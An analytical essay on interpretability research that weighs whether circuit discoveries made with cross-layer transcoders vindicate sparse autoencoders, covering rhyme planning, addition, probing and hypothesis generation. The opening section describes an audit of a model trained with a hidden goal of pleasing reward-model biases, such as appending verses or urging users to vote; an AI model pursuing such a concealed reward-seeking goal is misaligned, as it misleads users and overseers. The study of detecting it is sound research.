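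*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams in the audit uncovered the model's hidden goal, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without these samples failed. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools used, and semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a strong baseline to compare them against. This makes sense because the training data included documents that openly described the model's biases, and a good search can lead an auditor to those documents, as a feature can. The autoencoders deserve some credit for helping to uncover the goal, but the auditors probably did not need them.

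Lindsey and colleagues later examined this model with attribution graphs. They knew about the goal from the start and wanted to find out how it affects the model's answers, so their study doesn't show that a graph could have exposed the goal. They trained a separate cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the documents about the biases but no dialogues between a user and an assistant.

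One feature represented the biases that those documents describe. It fired on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers presented in the dialogue format, but on only one of the same texts without the format. That text asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases each fired on between 19 and 100 of the dialogues and on at most three of the plain texts. The researchers conclude that the model represents these biases whenever it acts as the assistant, even if they have nothing to do with the conversation.

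A researcher could run this comparison with any dictionary that has a suitable feature, because it doesn't depend on the graph or on features that write to several layers. An autoencoder might have given the same result, and Anthropic had trained some on this model. The acknowledgments in the circuit study call that training "enabling work", but the study doesn't describe what the autoencoders contributed.

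The graphs were more useful for explaining specific answers. When someone asks this model for a poem, it usually adds a second verse about the poem itself. The documents describe this as something reward models rate highly, but nobody had trained the model directly to do it. In the graph for the first word of the extra verse, the bias features and features about poetry together activate features for adding something to a finished text. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

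In another example, the model listed law schools and then changed the subject. In 50 samples, it told the user to call emergency services 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In this graph, the bias features contributed only weakly, and stronger paths ran from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, straight to "chocolate". Unlike the extra verse, this was a habit the model had practised in training, so it seems to have learned a direct link in addition to its general tendency to produce what reward models score highly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they affected the answer in both cases. The graph showed that they mattered much less for the chocolate, which a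 list of active features would not have shown.

### Who supplied what

None of these studies repeated one of Anthropic's graph analyses on the same model with a different dictionary, so the table can't separate the contribution of the cross-layer design from that of transcoders in general.

| Finding | Known before the graph | What the transcoder features and graph added | Main result of the interventions | Part played by sparse autoencoders |
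|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Models often represent an unnamed middle step | A "Texas" step and a shortcut on the same prompt | Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" | None |
| Planning of rhymes | Activations contain some information about later text | Features for planned words at the line break, in about half the poems | The model ends its line with an injected word in 70% of cases | None |
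| Known and unknown names | Features for both kinds of name, with effects on refusal and attention | Refusal by default, which familiar names suppress | Boosting known-answer features makes the model invent an answer | Found the features first |
| Addition | Many neurons follow simple numerical rules | Paths that connect the rules, with lookup table features | Replacing one lookup table feature changes 1995 to 1998 | None |
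| Hidden goals | The goal itself, from the game | How bias features contribute to particular answers | The probability of the extra verse falls from about 48% to 12% | Among the tools in the earlier audit |

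## The argument that circuit discoveries vindicate sparse autoencoders

A defender of sparse autoencoders could use the circuit findings against the poor task results as follows:

1. People should judge a tool for basic science by the discoveries it makes possible, not by its scores on practical tasks.
2. The circuit findings of 2025 are real discoveries.
3. Sparse autoencoders produced them.
4. The findings therefore vindicate sparse autoencoders.

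The conclusion follows only if "sparse autoencoder" means the same thing throughout the argument. To answer the critics, it must also mean what it means in the task studies, which tested dictionaries that reconstruct their input activations.

### Who argues this way

Few people, if any, assert all four steps. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They try to explain why sparse autoencoders do badly in some studies and well in others. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. Researchers who build a probe for names of basketball players choose the concept in advance, but when they ask what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem, the concept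 is the answer they are looking for. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern known concepts and that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones.

They describe two positive results in detail. One is a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text, which does use a sparse autoencoder. The other is Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, from which they take the examples of the model planning the word "rabbit" and adding 36 and 59. A table of concepts "learned from SAEs" includes Anthropic's features for rabbits, the Byzantine Empire and "Can't answer", and the text describes an active "SAE neuron" for words that rhyme with "it". These features all come from Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder.

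Peng and colleagues openly call transcoders and other closely related methods SAEs "for convenience", and they note in a footnote that Anthropic's methods differ slightly from SAEs. However, this definition is in an introductory section that they invite readers familiar with SAEs to skip. They conclude that sparse autoencoders deserve more research despite the negative results, which is a weaker claim than vindication, and they accept that other methods may be better for known concepts.

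*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, makes the claim about the circuits more directly. It explains how Sam Marks's work made it possible to trace circuits through autoencoder features by adding error nodes, then says Anthropic used this method for its circuits. Anthropic did use error nodes, but the features came from a transcoder. The post doesn't otherwise overstate the value of sparse autoencoders, and it admits that they were no help in agarriga's own research.

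Other accounts don't mention a particular dictionary. Fortune (2025), for example, quotes Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on what "our interpretability techniques" revealed. The four steps are therefore best treated as a pattern of reasoning that is easy to fall into when terminology is loose, rather than as any person's or group's stated position.

### Should discoveries count for more than task scores?

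Some critics of sparse autoencoders partly accept the first premise. In an exchange that Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that most of the cool applications of sparse autoencoders are in discovery and hypothesis generation. He leaned towards thinking that the field should focus mainly on these uses, but saw good arguments on both sides. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues warn that benchmarks can mislead, or measure only a proxy for understanding.

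A commenter in the same discussion gave a reason to distrust probing in particular. A model might use a concept close but not identical to harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". An autoencoder that found the concept the model actually uses would then do worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested testing instead whether the features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

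But task scores are also evidence about the science. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the "living room" feature on French text, and its failure there shows that the label is too broad, which is a problem for scientists as well as for people building classifiers.

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues required autoencoders to find features that nobody had specified, not to perform a practical task. Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for this kind of work, yet three of the four architectures missed more than 90% of the features. A tool that misses most features can still lead to discoveries, but this negative result doesn't fit the division between known and unknown concepts.

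Methods for discovery can also be compared with simpler baselines. Semantic search did well in the hidden-goals audit, and ordinary probes did well at revealing misleading patterns in a dataset. In both cases, people were looking for something they couldn't name beforehand, and the autoencoder had little or no clear advantage. One commenter on the DeepMind post liked the transcoder papers as a way to generate hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether such methods do this better than techniques that need no access to a model's activations.

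Peng and colleagues have a better argument for their distinction, which concerns unreliable features. Suppose a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, but it fires on only half of them. The researchers can label the protest headlines themselves and test the idea without the feature, so its errors do little harm. A classifier built on the same feature would miss half of the protest headlines. This is a good reason to accept lower accuracy from a tool for discovery, as long as someone does the follow-up test.

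People also disagree about how much discovery is worth. Marks thinks perhaps only 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects most of it to come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. By that estimate, a tool could be excellent at discovery and still not provide most of the value he expects from interpretability.

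### Are the circuit findings real discoveries?

The second premise is mostly true, although some of the findings may apply less widely than people assume. According to the joint review, several groups have rebuilt the attribution graph method and reproduced many of the original findings on open models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, also activates "Texas" features before "Austin" features and has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The method has also produced new findings. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, which it uses to interpret "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the start of a new clause. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

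A finding can be real but incomplete. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to show this structure and instead contain lookup table features. Lindsey and colleagues explain that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a smooth structure into separate features. The lookup table features passed their intervention tests, but they may be fragments of a simpler mechanism.

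Other researchers have had the most trouble reproducing the rhyming result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for a plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. A survey of every active feature there found no unusual concentration of features for the coming rhyme. Steering at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

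A poor transcoder could explain both of these results, so Jacopin also ran a test without one. He replaced the residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the activations from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. The test could detect effects as small as 1.4%, so any plan stored at the line break of these poems has very little influence.

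These models are much smaller than the ones in which Maar and colleagues found the clearest effects, and the location of a plan may also vary between models. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B towards a new rhyme at either the last word of the first line or the line break, but steering Llama 3.1 8B at the line break had no effect. Jacopin's results therefore don't refute the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rests on interventions in that model. But they do make it a mistake to cite planning at the line break as a general fact about language models.

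### Did sparse autoencoders produce the findings?

Most of the circuit discoveries did not come from sparse autoencoders in the narrow sense of the term. The features for known and unknown names did, and sparse autoencoders also helped in the hidden-goals audit, but Anthropic's circuits came from a transcoder.

Many researchers use the term more broadly, and the family has several competing names. Ameisen and colleagues call sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders "sparse coding models". *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by the research group EleutherAI, has "SAE" in its title but "sparse coders" in its summary. Tom McGrath, a contributor to the joint review, prefers "interpreter models" because he cares about the goal of understanding models more than the details of any method.

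Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, call transcoders a variant of sparse autoencoders. They trained transcoders on a language model that identifies types of cells from lists of active genes. In a circuit for recognising a cell from the lining of an artery, they found features for three genes that biologists associate with such cells. They also say that transcoders are better suited to extracting circuits than standard autoencoders. The two claims are compatible, but calling transcoders a variant doesn't establish whether an autoencoder would have found the same circuit, and Hosokawa and colleagues didn't train one to check.

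The third premise is true or false depending on which sense one uses:

| Meaning of "sparse autoencoder" | Did it produce the circuit findings? | What the findings then support |
|---|---|---|
| A dictionary that reconstructs the activations it reads | Only parts of a few | A modest claim about known and unknown names |
| Any sparse dictionary | Yes, together with the graph machinery | The claim that some sparse dictionary is useful for tracing circuits |

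The argument seems to work only if we read the third premise in the broad sense and the conclusion in the narrow one. If we use the broad sense throughout, the conclusion is reasonable, but we learn nothing from it about the dictionaries that did badly in the task studies. Similarly, someone might defend bicycles against the charge that they are slow by pointing out that "cycles" have won many races, when the winners were motorcycles. Bicycles and motorcycles have a lot in common, but motorcycle wins are very little evidence of how fast a bicycle is.

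The difference matters because Peng and colleagues do more than list the concepts that are active at some point in a text. An autoencoder might well give a similar list, but they also write that the "SAE" suggests the model plans its second line in advance, and that features for the last digit and the approximate size "combine to produce" 95. Both conclusions depended on the graph. A list of active features would have contained "rabbit" among many other things, with no sign that it mattered for the last word.

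The joint review divides the credit more carefully. It says sparse autoencoders and related methods can reveal many of the concepts a model represents, with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as examples. It credits the discovery of new mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku to attribution graphs, combined with suitable prompts and interventions.

### The shared hypothesis

A defender could concede that sparse autoencoders did not make the discoveries, but argue that the discoveries support the idea behind sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders and transcoders are both based on the assumption that a model's activity on any text involves a small number of features from a very large set, and that these features are the right units for explaining that activity. If circuits built from such features turn out to be real, that would support the assumption for both methods.

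This is a fair point, but how much it helps depends on whether the findings would have been surprising if the assumption were false. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that learned sparse features are the right units, and that researchers would find these circuits with a probability of 80% if they are. If the probability would be only 20% otherwise, the findings should raise your confidence to

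$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

If it would be 60% otherwise, the same calculation gives only about 57%. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth for some of the findings. Arora and colleagues found a step from city to state among ordinary neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues found many of the rules for addition there. The rhyme findings may deserve more weight, since researchers looked for a plan because of the features.

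The two kinds of dictionary also rest on different assumptions. An autoencoder fits well if an activation vector is the sum of a few directions, whereas a transcoder fits well if a few simple units can compute what the MLP computes. In the earlier example of an MLP that computes an absolute difference, one feature was enough to describe the output, but computing it took two. Success with transcoders is therefore only indirect evidence for the assumption behind autoencoders.

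A true hypothesis doesn't guarantee a good method either. The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues consisted of sparse features, and most of the autoencoders still missed them. The shared hypothesis gives sparse autoencoders none of the kinds of credit set out earlier, though it is a reason to keep looking for sparse features, perhaps with better methods. Citing it in response to the task results may even weaken the case for sparse autoencoders, because the more confident you are that the right features exist, the more a failure to find them counts against the training method.

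### Descent from sparse autoencoder research

Another reply is that transcoders would not exist, or would have arrived later, without the work on sparse autoencoders. There is good evidence for this. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders have nearly the same formulas, and error nodes were first used in circuits made of autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues also thank Senthooran Rajamanoharan for advice on implementing sparse autoencoders with JumpReLU, the activation function they used in their transcoder. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the DeepMind post that reported the disappointing probing results.

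Sparse autoencoders therefore deserve credit for enabling this later work. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the research of 2023 and 2024 was wasted, because its benefits should include the methods that came out of it. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, and a fair assessment of that view has to count transcoders among the benefits. Their co-author Arthur Conmy counted them in the discussion and still thought the benefits were too small.

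But crediting sparse autoencoders with enabling later methods doesn't change the task results, which measure what sparse autoencoders can do now. Some of the credit also belongs to earlier methods, such as the sparse dictionary learning that neuroscientists developed to analyse recordings of neurons.

Describing one method as a descendant of another can also hide how they differ. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of early commitment in small transformers, correctly describes cross-layer transcoders as descendants of sparse dictionary learning, but then says that they decompose the residual stream. That is true of an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, but not of a cross-layer transcoder.

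### Findings that began with autoencoder features

The reply with the most direct evidence is that researchers made some of the discoveries with sparse autoencoders, including those about known and unknown names. This is evidence against the charge that autoencoder features are useless, but not against the charge that a probe would have worked as well.

Maar and colleagues provide a similar but weaker case for rhymes. In a public sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they found a feature that fires on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to fire at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, where the model could be planning the next line. It doesn't fire at the line break after the second line, when the couplet is finished and needs no plan. The pattern held across 100 couplets. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't selective for the line break in this way, which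 fits with the failure of steering in that model.

Maar and colleagues call these observations suggestive. They are good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can detect a planned rhyme, which somewhat weakens the claim that the discovery would not have happened without the transcoder. But Maar and colleagues published in January 2026, ten months after Anthropic, and already knew where to look, so the autoencoder gets no credit for the original discovery.

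### The reverse error

People can also make the reverse mistake of counting the failures of sparse autoencoders against transcoders. Smith and colleagues tested only autoencoders in their probing experiments. They concluded from these and other results that "SAE based techniques (transcoders, crosscoders, etc)" are also unlikely to be a game-changer soon and may never be.

This was a sensible forecast about probing. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. The same reasoning applies to a transcoder, whose features $z$ are a function of the MLP's input $x$ and so can't contain any information that isn't in $x$. A simple probe could still do better on the features if they held the information in a more convenient form, but later tests found that transcoders are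 in general no better for probing than autoencoders or neurons. Transcoders also share some of the defects that Smith and colleagues mention, such as absorption.

The inference is much weaker for circuit tracing, because no probing experiment measures the value of the fixed weights that make transcoders useful there. Steering is a different case. Peng and colleagues summarise a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and further training both made models discuss a given concept better than steering with an autoencoder did. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions, and that would still be true if the steering used a transcoder.

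A result for one dictionary is therefore evidence about another only if the reason for the result applies to both. Someone who defends sparse autoencoders with the successes of transcoders can't then ignore the failures of sparse autoencoders when judging transcoders. Peng and colleagues come close to making that defense. Under their broad definition, the family gets credit for what a cross-layer transcoder found in Claude, while the failures they discuss come from studies of ordinary autoencoders. Smith and colleagues instead apply the failures of autoencoders to transcoders, though only in a prediction, and "game-changer" is such a high bar that transcoders could be valuable for circuits without proving that prediction wrong.

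### A defence that survives

Sparse autoencoders have a good defence that doesn't rely on the transcoder findings. They can suggest concepts that nobody thought to specify, which is valuable when researchers can then check the suggestions by other means.

The best evidence is the other positive result in the paper by Peng and colleagues, a method that Movva and colleagues developed for generating hypotheses. They start with texts that have a measured outcome, such as news headlines and the engagement each received. They train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise what a text means, and select the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each feature, and the descriptions become hypotheses about what attracts readers. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than selecting directly from the embeddings,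 prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. Most other evidence for sparse autoencoders doesn't include a comparison with several alternatives.

Peng and colleagues list other, similar uses. One group compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. Another studied the human preference data that developers use to train chat models and found that people often preferred toxic answers. Biologists have trained autoencoders on protein models and found features that predict whether a protein is stable at high temperatures. MIT News reports that Bonnie Berger's laboratory also used a sparse autoencoder to study how protein language models make their predictions.

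This defence holds up even if sparse features are not the true units of a model's computation, because a hypothesis about headlines is right or wrong whatever role the feature behind it plays in the model. For the same reason, Movva and colleagues' success is evidence that sparse autoencoders help analyse text, not that they help explain how language models work. For evidence that they help explain models, a defender can point to the features for known and unknown names, and to the attention heads that compare "banana" with "yellow", which Kamath and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders.

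The claim is also compatible with the task results. Someone who wants to detect a known target, such as harmful requests, should still train a linear probe. But a researcher has a reason to try a sparse autoencoder, alongside methods that need less compute, when they don't yet know what is wrong with a dataset.
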